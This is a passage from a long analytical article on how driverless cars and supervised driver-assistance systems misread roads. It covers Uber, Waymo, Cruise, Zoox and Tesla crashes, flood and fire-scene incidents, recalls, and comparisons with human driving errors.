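The ADS did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then held off braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay, which it called "action suppression", to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, the software calculated that braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

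Uber changed most of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software kept an object's history when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked at once, even when braking could only reduce the force of the impact. Uber also left on the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which it had previously switched off whenever the ADS was driving. In the company's simulation of the crash, the updated ADS recognized the woman as a pedestrian from 290 feet away and braked in time to miss her. But the simulation replayed a known crash, and Uber had restricted its real tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It reported no increase in false alarms at that speed, but that doesn't show how the software would have performed at 45 mph.

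Other companies' later designs addressed some of the same weaknesses. Cruise's software treated an unidentified object as a possible person, which was much safer than treating it as a fixture, although it could still lose track of an object it had failed to identify. In May 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled software that could lose track of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user right beside the vehicle. Zoox argued in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that this was very unlikely while the vehicle was moving, and that a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff, so the vehicle does not rely on tracking alone to detect that it has hit someone.

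### The pickup and the bus

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards down the center turn lane, which is not meant for through traffic. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A driverless Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

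Waymo left the cause field blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), but described how the towed pickup was positioned. The wheels on its rearmost axle were turned, so it stayed at an angle to the tow truck. When a pickup is towed backwards, its steered wheels are at the back. If they are turned and rolling on the road, the body settles at the angle that lets those wheels point straight down the road. The pickup then moves straight ahead while lying diagonally across two lanes.

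According to Waymo, the automated driving system may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". Waymo did not specify the faulty assumption. It may have been that a towed vehicle swings in behind the vehicle pulling it, as a trailer does, or that a vehicle goes where it points. Both are right nearly all the time, but here either would have led the software to predict that the pickup would move left, out of the Waymo car's lane.

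On Waymo's account this was a failure of knowledge, because the cars expected the pickup to move out of the way and knowing exactly where it was would not have helped. Yet a human driver would hardly need to understand towing to avoid it. The pickup had been sticking out into the lane for some time, and the easiest prediction was that it would continue to do so. A person might still have scraped it through impatience or inattention, but two people would be unlikely to do so within minutes of each other. The two Waymo cars ran the same software, so the second was in effect the same driver meeting the same pickup again, without having learned from the first collision.

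Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between December 20 and January 12. It did not describe how the new software works, so the filing doesn't show whether the repair covers only pickups with turned wheels or also other unusual loads, such as a garden shed on a flatbed. NHTSA seems to have had this in mind when it asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), how its system accounts for normally stationary objects that are moving, such as things on a trailer.

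The articulated bus case is better documented and stranger. On March 23, 2023, a San Francisco city bus with a flexible joint in the middle pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car and then slowed. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph, damaging its own front fender.

A natural guess is that the software treated the bus as one rigid body. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, gave a version of this explanation in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In her account, Cruise's model used the dimensions of a normal bus to estimate where the back of the bus was, and rejected lidar data that showed the correct position.

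According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the automated driving system had detected both sections of the articulated bus and recognized that it could bend. As the bus pulled out, its rear section completely hid the front. The software kept predicting the movement of the hidden front section and assumed that it was driving on and that the rear would follow, although the rear was slowing down in full view of the sensors.

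Cruise gave the same explanation in its recall filing. A company has no obvious reason to invent something so specific, though Cruise's later dealings with regulators are a reason for some caution. The two accounts agree on the main point that the automated driving system gave more weight to a model of the bus than to measurements of the part right in front of it.

If Cruise's account is correct, the software represented the bus as two connected sections, which people might expect it to have failed to do. It also kept tracking an object that was hidden, as the babies in Mitchell's essay do. But it used the front section's movement to predict the rear's, and did not infer from the rear's slowing that the front must be slowing too. A simpler program that treated the rear section as a plain box would probably have braked in time. Cruise traced the fault to something it had added in a software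 release that January, ten weeks before the crash.

Cruise updated its 300 affected systems within two days. By then its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles and met such buses every day without another collision of this kind. Cruise's simulations suggested that the error occurred only with a rare combination of positions, speed and timing, in which the bus slowed within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. Human drivers often hit vehicles from behind, but usually because they are distracted or following too closely. An attentive driver who sees the back of a bus getting nearer will brake, whatever the front is doing.

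Predictions about other drivers can fail in a similar way. On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas approached a car that was coming slowly from the side. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the car would continue forward. The car stopped to give way instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but hit it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox described the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds over 40 mph.

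People also guess wrong about whether another driver will pull out, so the Zoox crash looks fairly human, but another crash in Cummings's IEEE Spectrum essay does not. In June 2022 a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because its software predicted that an oncoming Prius was about to turn as well. The Prius drove into the Cruise car, and passengers in both cars were injured. The Prius had been going too fast to make the turn, whatever its driver intended, and a person would probably have ruled the turn out without thinking.

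In all of these crashes, the ADS relied on a single prediction of what would happen next. Better predictions would help, but so would a planner that leaves room for the prediction to be wrong. A car that kept its distance from the pickup until the pickup had moved would have been delayed by a few seconds.

### The pole and the gates

A car cannot avoid everything its sensors detect, or it would stop for every plastic bag. It has to estimate what it can safely hit, and Mitchell's examples of the paper bag and the broken glass illustrate this problem. Waymo's perception system gives objects what the company calls a damage score, presumably an estimate of the harm a collision would do.

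On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole. The Robot Report put its speed at 8 mph and described yellow stripes along both sides of the alley that marked the path for vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface where cars drive.
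- The perception system had given the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for instance because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The list helps explain how a car could drive for years among poles with this fault. Most utility poles stand behind a curb, and a car that stays off the curb misses the pole without having to judge what the pole is made of. In an alley, a trash can beside the pole might have had the same effect. The low score mattered only when nothing else kept the car away from the pole.

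The pole crash also shows that perception and knowledge are hard to separate inside an ADS. The car seems to have detected an upright object in the right place, but it wrongly treated the object as something that would do little damage. That error concerns what a wooden pole does to a car, yet it occurred in the perception system. It was a failure of fairly basic physical commonsense. People also hit poles, usually while reversing, drunk or looking at something else, but it is hard to imagine a sober driver steering slowly into one in plain view.

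Waymo fixed the problem with new software that improved the car's response to poles and new maps that put a hard edge around them. All 672 affected vehicles had both by June 6. The map fix works only for poles that someone has marked, so the software matters more for new or unmapped ones.

Eight days before the pole crash, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 22 incidents involving Waymo cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) reports that 17 of them were crashes and none caused injuries. Some of the cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles. The agency wrote to Waymo in June that several of these were "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

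Collisions with gates and chains led to a separate recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, seven cited by the agency and nine more supplied by Waymo. Waymo attributed them either to how its software detected the barrier or to how the car then responded. This explanation doesn't establish whether the cars failed to see the barriers or failed to treat them as barriers, and the answer may differ between collisions.

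Both explanations are plausible. A chain is thin and a gate is mostly gaps, so a laser scan may pick up only a few scattered points. If the software treats a space with few points as empty, the car will drive into a chain. But people avoid these barriers partly because they know what they are for. A driver who sees two posts at the entrance to a closed parking lot may suspect that something is hanging between them and slow down to look. Human drivers also hit chains, particularly at night, so one collision is not necessarily evidence of an inhuman weakness, though sixteen such collisions suggest a systematic problem.

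Waymo was already working on the problem when the investigation began, and it finished updating the fleet on December 26, 2024. It said the update had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 and cited both the pole and the gate recalls.

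That same month, at 4:11 a.m. in Los Angeles, a Waymo car stopped for a closed barrier arm at the entrance to a parking lot, then moved forward at about 2 mph and hit it, according to a crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The initial stop suggests that the car had detected the arm and responded correctly, so the fault probably lay in whatever made it start again. The collision shows that the update had not covered every kind of barrier, though one slow collision doesn't contradict Waymo's claim of an improvement.

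Waymo's recalls in 2026 had more to do with interpreting scenes than with identifying single objects. In November, for example, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### Moons and billboards in supervised cars

The best-known misreadings come from supervised driver assistance, not driverless taxis, but they illustrate some mistakes that camera-based software can make.

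In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of his or her car repeatedly mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light on a highway. The car was using Full Self-Driving, which Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* notes is a Level 2 system. The moon was low and unusually yellow that night, and in a single picture such a moon can look much like a yellow light. Levin's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* collects similar cases, including the sun mistaken for a red light and a Burger King sign mistaken for a stop sign. The feature that responded to lights and signs was still in testing, and owners had to switch it on.

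The moon case is mostly a perception failure, since a car that had labeled the moon correctly would have driven on. Tracking the light over time should also have exposed the error. At 65 mph, a car passes a real traffic light 300 feet ahead in about three seconds, while the moon never gets any closer. A detailed map provides another check. In 2018, Uber's test cars already carried maps that included the traffic signals on their routes, so a yellow light over a stretch of highway without signals would have conflicted with the map.

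Another Tesla misinterpreted traffic lights that were being carried by a truck ahead of it. The software lacked the practical knowledge that a signal controls traffic only once someone has installed it at a junction. A perfect picture would not have solved the problem, because the objects really were traffic lights.

Billboards, like the one in Mitchell's anecdote, lie somewhere between the two. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes how Andy Weedman's Tesla kept braking for a billboard that reminded drivers to stop for school buses and showed a stop sign. The software correctly identified the sign's shape, color and word, but it treated a picture of a sign as an instruction to stop. A person avoids this mistake by taking in the whole billboard at once. The billboard wasn't meant to fool cars, unlike the tricks people have since played on robotaxis.

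Levin suggests it is arguably safer for a Tesla to recognize too many lights and signs than too few. That is true at a junction, but needless braking can also cause crashes. In April 2024, a Zoox test car with a safety driver braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was apparently trying to overtake hit the car from behind, according to a recall filing with NHTSA. To try to prevent this kind of crash, Uber had made its car wait a second before emergency braking.

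### How people misread the road

The closest human equivalent is a driver who stops at a junction, looks toward an approaching motorcycle, and pulls out in front of it. Afterward the driver often insists the road was empty. Crash researchers call this a "looked but failed to see" error. The image of the motorcycle reaches the driver's eyes, but the driver is looking for cars and does not notice it. In one psychology experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice somebody in a gorilla suit walking through the players.

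People also misjudge motion. They tend to think a small vehicle will arrive later than a large one at the same distance and speed, so a driver may notice a motorcycle and still pull out in front of it. This is a wrong prediction about a correctly identified object, much like the ones Waymo and Zoox reported.

To someone who didn't know about human attention, a driver failing to see a motorcycle in broad daylight would look as bizarre as a driverless car hitting a pole in an alley. The driver's mistake seems ordinary because everybody has made one like it, so a crash can look inhuman just because it is unfamiliar.

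Human and software errors do follow different patterns. A driver who misses one motorcycle will notice most of the others, because attention varies from moment to moment. Software monitors the whole scene continuously, but it can repeat a mistake whenever the same conditions recur, as it did with the pickup in Phoenix. A good fix then reaches every car in the fleet within days or weeks. Nobody can update human drivers that way, and they have long been pulling out in front of motorcycles.

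In Tempe, both kinds of error occurred in the same car. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, looked down about six seconds before the impact, and looked up about one second before it. This was distraction rather than looking without seeing. The ADS tracked the woman for nearly all of that time but failed to identify her as crossing the road. Uber had relied on the operator to handle emergencies that the software could not, after cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn. When testing resumed, Uber put the second person back and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

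## Driving into flood water, wet concrete and fireworks

Unlike the pole, the gates and the towed pickup, some hazards lie flat on the road or replace its surface. A car that checks only for obstacles will treat the road as clear.

Waymo had been carrying passengers in San Antonio for about eight weeks when a storm on April 20, 2026 dropped 4.42 inches of rain on the city's airport, according to WMMO (2026). The empty Waymo car that drove into the flood that day ended up in Salado Creek. *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (Clayton, 2026) describes another empty Waymo that got stranded in flood water near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive about two weeks earlier.

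### Why the car slowed but did not stop

Waymo wrote in its recall filing with NHTSA that its cars "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. Waymo did not say why, so outsiders can only infer the cause.

The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the problem to the lack of a "hard-stop condition" for water. This is a guess, and the filing is weak evidence against it. If the software had no way of stopping for water, the problem should have been the same on slow streets, but Waymo described the defect as limited to fast ones.

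Speed could matter for two reasons. Stopping on a 40 mph road risks a rear-end collision, so a planner that weighs this risk against water that is only *potentially* too deep may slow the car rather than stop it. Alternatively, the car may have recognized the water too late. A car needs about 110 feet to stop from 40 mph under firm braking, and from farther away than that, its sensors view a flat surface at a very shallow angle. The first explanation seems more likely, because Waymo reported that the car continued at reduced speed, not that it ran out of room.

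Slowing down is the right response to a deep puddle. If the water is deep enough to float the car, it achieves very little and gives any current more time to push the car. It may therefore be a poor compromise when the depth is uncertain.

The Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV that Waymo uses, weighs roughly 4,800 pounds and covers about 95 square feet of road. Each inch of water above the level of its floor adds about 500 pounds of lift, so ten inches would lift the whole car if none leaked in. The floor is about six inches off the ground, so the car would float in about 16 inches of water. It would lose its grip on the road well before that. The National Weather Service warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars, and two feet can carry away SUVs and trucks.

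### What it takes to judge a surface

No sensor on the car measures those inches directly. Still water can reflect a lidar beam away from the car, so little of it returns. Radar mostly bounces off the surface too. Cameras pick up whatever the water reflects, and Waymo (2022) lists reflections from wet roads among the ways weather affects its system. Motor1 reports that Waymo's cars use their sensors to gauge depth, drive through small puddles and divert around deeper water. After the floods of spring 2026, The Star's *Waymo's self-driving cars are getting stuck in floods* (2026) reported that the software had trouble detecting depth.

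People can't see the depth either, so they infer it. If the curb has disappeared, the water is at least as deep as the curb is high. Ripples and drifting branches show a current. Drivers can roughly judge the depth by how far the water comes up another car's wheels. A barricade means somebody has already checked, and locals know which underpass floods every spring. None of these clues is fully reliable. For example, a pickup can get through water that would float a small car, and the driver of a small car may follow it in.

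A driverless car with a map that records the height of the road should be able to judge the depth of standing water better than a person can. The surface of standing water is level, so if its edge crosses the road 18 inches above the lowest point of a dip, the water at the lowest point is about 18 inches deep. This method works less well when water is flowing or has washed away part of the road, but it would work at many flooded underpasses. It is unclear from the recall filing whether Waymo's software uses it.

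### The recall and the Atlanta flood

Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. Recall 26E026 covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation automated driving system. The interim remedy was the weather and map limits that kept cars away from fast roads likely to flood.

This was a reasonable emergency measure, but it worked only if Waymo could tell in advance where the water would be. NHTSA's May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked the filing "Remedy Not Supplied" and required Waymo to submit an amended report describing a remedy.

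Nine days later, on May 20, heavy rain hit Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street and was stuck for about an hour (O'Kane, 2026, *Waymo pauses Atlanta service as its robotaxis keep driving into floods*). *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (Semafor, 2026) describes footage of a car standing in water almost up to its headlights. Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", which omits that it drove into the water.

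Every affected car had received the interim limits by April 20, and Waymo confirmed to AJC (2026), the website of the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, that its flood measures were in place at the time. It said the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo also uses other weather signals, but evidently none kept the car off that street.

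One passenger's ride that day is more revealing than the car in the footage. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, set out on what is normally a 20-minute commute. Her Waymo got stuck three times:

- It pulled over for safety into a church parking lot that was itself flooded, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself.
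- Under a bridge, it took the right lane, where the water was deeper, while other cars were getting through on the left. An agent had to reverse it out again.

A different car, with a human driver, eventually took Knudsen the rest of the way. The journey lasted two and a half hours.

These failures don't closely match the problem that prompted the recall. A Waymo spokesperson had described that problem as "specific to higher-speed roadways", according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026), but a church parking lot is not a higher-speed roadway. On the second occasion the car did not slow down, so it may have failed to detect the water or judged it shallow. Either would be a different fault from the one in San Antonio.

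The parking lot and the right lane may have the same explanation. Engineers build most streets slightly higher in the middle so that rain runs off toward the gutters. In a flood, the deepest water is often next to the curb, where a cautious car pulls over. Pulling over was the wrong move here, as it was for the Cruise car on 5th Street. Most people would also have grown warier after getting stuck once, but nothing in Knudsen's account suggests that the car did.

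A weather forecast would not help a car with flooding unrelated to the weather, such as from a burst water main. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to such flooding, and Waymo did not answer.

Waymo suspended service in several cities after the storm and resumed it in Atlanta later in May. Personal injury lawyer Amy Witherite called the resumption premature in a statement reported by AJC (2026). She argued that companies should have to show that their cars can drive safely in bad weather before operating on the city's streets, much as new drivers must prove they can handle ordinary roads.

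### The September update and the November storm

*Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars returned to the city's roads in May without riders. Passenger rides resumed in September. *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (CultureMap San Antonio, 2026) reports that Waymo had adjusted its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain, and had updated its software to detect flood water better and change the car's route. The software update is the closest thing to a final remedy that Waymo has described, because it concerns what a car does when it meets water. Waymo gave no test results with it.

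During a storm in San Francisco on November 18, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street at about 10:20 a.m. and had flooded two lanes. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and stayed there, blocking one of the few lanes still usable, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. The woman who filmed it complained that the car was in the shallowest lane. Elsewhere in the city, a rider reported that a Waymo had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half as it came to flooded streets.

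This was the opposite of the San Antonio error, and much less dangerous. If the car on Oak Street misjudged the water, it delayed people, whereas a passenger in the San Antonio car could have drowned. Still, blocking the last passable lane in a flood can trap other drivers while the water rises. A human driver would probably have watched other cars getting through and followed them.

The November storm doesn't show that the update worked. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists another Waymo as disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, though it is unclear whether the car had driven into water. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service around 11 a.m.

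On November 23 Waymo paused service again, this time before the rain came. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the forecast combined severe storms with the highest tides of the year. Seven months after San Antonio, Waymo was still relying partly on keeping its cars out of floods. But city officials were also asking residents to avoid nonessential travel, so the pause was in line with the advice to everyone else.

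### How often people drive into floods

Human judgment of flood water is poor. According to figures cited by the National Weather Service, more than half of flood drownings in the United States happen when somebody drives into dangerous water. Sharon Ashley and Walker Ashley compiled a database of more than 4,500 American flood deaths between 1959 and 2005 and found that most of those with known circumstances involved vehicles. South-central Texas, which includes San Antonio, was one of the areas with the most deaths. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) nonetheless treats the San Antonio case as an example of the trouble driverless cars have without "a human driver's judgment".

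On June 12, 2025, ten months before the Waymo flood, flash flooding in San Antonio killed 13 people. Most of them died after the water carried more than a dozen vehicles off a road and into Beitel Creek, a tributary of the same Salado Creek. The Atlanta storm of May 2026 left multiple vehicles submerged on the Downtown Connector, the freeway through the city center, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. About 15 minutes after the Waymo stopped on Oak Street, San Francisco firefighters rescued two people from their cars in flood water across town.

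Many human drivers see flood water, slow down and carry on, just as the San Antonio car did, so the claim that no human would drive into a flood is false. Their reasons are usually different from the car's: they want to get home, they have driven that road many times, or they saw the car in front get through. The empty taxi was under no such pressure and could have waited for the water to go down.

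Deaths don't show how often people make this mistake, though, because most drivers who enter flood water get out alive and nobody counts them. A rough comparison suggests that Waymo's cars did worse than local drivers. CultureMap San Antonio put the city's fleet at a few dozen cars, and floods caught two of them in about eight weeks. If the fleet numbered 50, the same rate among a million private cars would mean 40,000 stranded or swept away. A taxi spends far more time on the road than a private car, but even if it drives ten times as much, the figure is still 4,000. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since it rests on two cases in the city where Waymo had the most trouble, and sensible people stay at home in a storm. But the gap is so large that some of it is probably real.

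### Wet concrete on Golden Gate Avenue

In August 2023, a few days after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to run their driverless services in San Francisco around the clock, a Cruise car drove into a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue and got stuck in wet concrete. InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Collides With San Francisco Fire Truck, One Injured* lists the incident among three embarrassments for the company within a week. The city's public works department said that cones marked off the site and that workers with flags stood at each end of the block.

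Fresh concrete is in some ways harder to judge than water. Whether it will hold a car depends on how long it has had to set. When a crew fills a hole in the road, it levels the concrete with the surrounding pavement, so a lidar scan shows a smooth, unobstructed street. A camera may pick up a darker, shinier patch, but new asphalt and damp roads also look darker and shinier.

The cones and workers would have kept out a person who had never heard of concrete, so the car did not need to know any of this. It is unclear whether the software failed to detect them, or detected them and found a gap that looked wide enough to drive through. Either way, the knowledge it lacked or misapplied was mainly practical knowledge of what a row of cones is for. Teaching the software to recognize wet concrete would have prevented a repeat, but the car might still have driven past similar cones into an open trench.

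Human drivers occasionally drive into wet concrete too, and local news covers it, but no agency publishes a count. It seems to be much rarer than driving into a flood. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. At Cruise's rate of one case in about five million miles, they would drive into wet concrete some 600,000 times a year, and the true number must be far smaller.

A single case gives a very unreliable estimate of how often such failures happen, and this one gets attention because it happened. There are thousands of possible rare situations, so any fleet will meet a few of them early by chance. Even so, the wet concrete is better evidence of an unusual weakness than the San Antonio flood, because sober people often misjudge water but seldom drive past flag-waving workers into a construction site.

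### Fireworks, stalled cars and flat batteries

On July 4, 2026, at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove over lit fireworks in the road, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). One, which was empty, caught fire on Connecticut Street. The other was carrying Rose Peterson, who filmed it rolling over a firework at a four-way stop. Waymo said the second incident caused no injuries or damage.

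Peterson said the car did not appear to slow down or react, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Waymo Robotaxis Face New Scrutiny After Fourth of July Incidents* (2026). Waymo said it was reviewing the incidents, but has not explained what the cars detected. The software may have treated the firework as small debris that would do little harm, much as it had given the pole in Phoenix a low damage score. A cardboard tube in the road is usually harmless. The smoke and sparks may not have helped the software recognize the danger, because driving software has to ignore a lot of exhaust, steam and spray to avoid braking behind every car on a cold morning.

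On the Fourth of July, a person hardly needs to think to know that a burning fuse means an explosion is coming. Most drivers at a stop sign would wait for the firework to finish. A driver who reached it at speed might well drive over it, particularly if it went off just in front of the car, and a few drivers would do it for fun. So the car's behavior at the four-way stop looks less human than the empty car's behavior in the Connecticut Street fire, where the public accounts don't establish how much warning the car had.

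The larger disruption that night came after the display at the Golden Gate Bridge, when dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock. Waymo blamed severe congestion and unplanned road closures, and the problem had little to do with recognizing fireworks. One resident reported sitting in traffic for two hours, and people got out of their cars to yell at the empty taxis. Some of the Waymo cars drove off once the traffic cleared, but others ran out of battery while idling and crews had to tow them.

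July 4 crowds are easy to predict even when the exact closures are not, so Waymo could have kept cars with a low charge away from the waterfront. Human drivers also get stuck in holiday traffic, and a few run out of fuel or charge, but they can switch off nearly everything while they wait. An ADS has to keep its sensors and computers running to detect when the car in front moves.

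## Entering fire and police scenes and blocking ambulances

The Waymo cars that stalled on the Fourth of July mostly delayed people, but a driverless car that drives into a fire scene, or stops in the wrong place at one, can hold up firefighters. The best early record comes from the San Francisco Fire Department. Its crews wrote dozens of reports about robotaxis in 2023, when the cars began to appear in the daytime instead of only after 2 a.m.

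### What the fire department counted

The local news site Mission Local (2023) obtained about 15 of the reports that spring. Crews had written 55 by August 8, and Mission Local (2023) published them with a second article. Crews used an "Unusual Occurrence" form until June, when the department renamed it "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

The reported incidents vary. In May a Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose outside a fire station on Powell Street, causing several thousand dollars in damage. In June robotaxis twice kept that station's engine from leaving, once for more than eight minutes. A firefighter reported that a Waymo on Dolores Street moved over for the fire truck, then turned sharply toward its rear bumper, so the firefighter sped up to get away.

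The reports don't show how many fires the cars passed without trouble, and crews did not report every incident. "I believe there are many more incidents that are not being reported," one crew member wrote in April. The rise in reported incidents during the year could reflect more cars, worse behavior by the cars or more diligent reporting.

Nobody seems to publish a count of how often human drivers obstruct fire crews, so only a rough comparison is possible. If the city had about 400 robotaxis, and its 400,000 or so private cars got in the way at the same rate per car, firefighters would have met about 275 such drivers a day. A robotaxi might drive ten times as much as a private car, which would lower the figure to about 27. A department that answers several hundred calls a day may well meet 27 drivers who fail to pull over or who block a street. The count alone doesn't show that robotaxis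 got in the way more often than people do, though unreported incidents would make the comparison worse for robotaxis.

The reports reveal more about what happened once a car was in the way. A human driver will usually move when a firefighter shouts. On May 9, a Waymo stopped behind a fire truck that was backing into its station. A firefighter pounded on the window until it opened, then spoke to a Waymo attendant, who could not move the car. The window rolled up mid-conversation, and the truck had to drive around the block.

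According to one report, a fire engine was reversing on Lincoln Way on June 12 with a firefighter behind it to guide the driver. Human drivers stopped, but a Cruise car kept coming and the firefighter had to get out of its way. With nobody guiding it, the engine hit a parked car.

### A hose, a flare and a downed wire

On February 9, 2023, an explosion and fire wrecked a garage drug lab in San Francisco's Sunset District. A driverless Waymo arrived and began inching toward one of the main hoses, which firefighters had just filled with water. A police officer shouted "No! You stay!" and put a lit flare in front of the car, which kept moving. Officers eventually put the car in park in the middle of the intersection.

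The officer's body camera doesn't show what the software had detected. The car's slow approach suggests that the software had detected something unusual and was treating the street as a tight spot to get through, when it should have left. A curious or confused human driver might also have crept toward the fire, but would almost certainly have stopped for the officer. The danger was greater than it looked on video, because a car that drives over a full hose can burst it or cut off the water.

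Cruise's cars behaved similarly. On January 22, one kept rolling toward hoses and firefighters on Hayes Street. A firefighter shouted at it twice and banged on the hood, but it stopped only when the firefighter smashed a window. Cruise told Mission Local that it was constantly improving its technology and was proud of its safety record. Fire officials spoke well of the companies' staff, but one official said "they do not have a good product".

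During a windstorm on March 21, two Cruise cars drove up Clay Street, through caution tape and into fallen overhead wires belonging to Muni, the city's transit agency. The wires, which had no power, caught on the equipment on the cars' roofs, and both cars kept driving uphill until the tension in the wires stopped them. According to the firefighter who wrote the report, one car failed to recognize the wire hanging in its path, and then failed to recognize that it was dragging the wire for half a block.

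A human driver in a hurry might go around a strip of tape. But two drivers in a row would be unlikely to drive through it toward hanging electric wires, and either would probably notice the noise on the roof. Six months later, on 5th Street, Cruise's software again failed to recognize what a car was dragging.

### Los Angeles and Austin

Some of these videos make the driving look worse than it was. At about 3:40 a.m. on November 28, 2025, a Waymo with a passenger drove through an intersection in Los Angeles where police were arresting a suspect after chasing a stolen vehicle. The suspect, lying on the ground, looked up. Waymo said that police vehicles blocked one street, so the car turned into an open area where other cars were driving (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025, *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff*). Police confirmed that they had not yet fully stopped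 traffic there, according to Newser. A human taxi driver could easily have made the same turn. *Self-Driving Waymo Taxi Enters LAPD Standoff Scene* (2025) reports that police said the intrusion did not affect the arrest, and that Waymo said it lasted about 15 seconds.

An incident in Austin the month before is harder to excuse. The Austin Chronicle reports that a Waymo entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. An empty fire hose lies almost flat, so software may reasonably classify it as safe to cross based only on its height, but a person who knows why firefighters have just laid it out would expect it to swell within minutes.

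On March 1, 2026, a gunman opened fire near a beer garden on Austin's West Sixth Street. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 were injured. About eight minutes after the first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m., a Waymo on its way to pick up a rider stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* describes a bystander's video in which a police officer speaks to the company through the car's speaker and, after at least a minute, the car drives into a parking garage.

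Captain Christa Stedman, a spokesperson for the county's emergency medical service, told Axios that the officer had quickly cleared the way and that there was no "significant impact to patient care". Roger Patterson, a commander in the same service, later told a city hearing that the ambulance had taken another route. Despite this difference, city officials agreed at the hearing that the blockage had not affected patients. They are probably right, since they had no obvious reason to protect Waymo. The outcome depended partly on luck, though, because a narrower street or a second blocked one could have made the delay much longer.

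Waymo's cars also caused a longer obstruction nearby that night. The fire department had set up a corridor for ambulances, and four or five Waymos were lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backed up behind them. Police and firefighters waved the cars on for several minutes while the traffic light cycled several times. The cars moved only after responders reached Waymo's remote assistance. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said at the hearing that driverless cars had struggled with human traffic control since July 2023, and that they obeyed traffic signals more than they obeyed the officers directing them.

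Waymo did not send anyone to the hearing. It told The Austin Chronicle that it had already answered the city's questions and provided a "detailed and confidential overview", including planned improvements to its emergency procedures. Because the overview is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the cars failed to detect the gestures, misread them or gave priority to the traffic light.

### Whether the cars were getting worse

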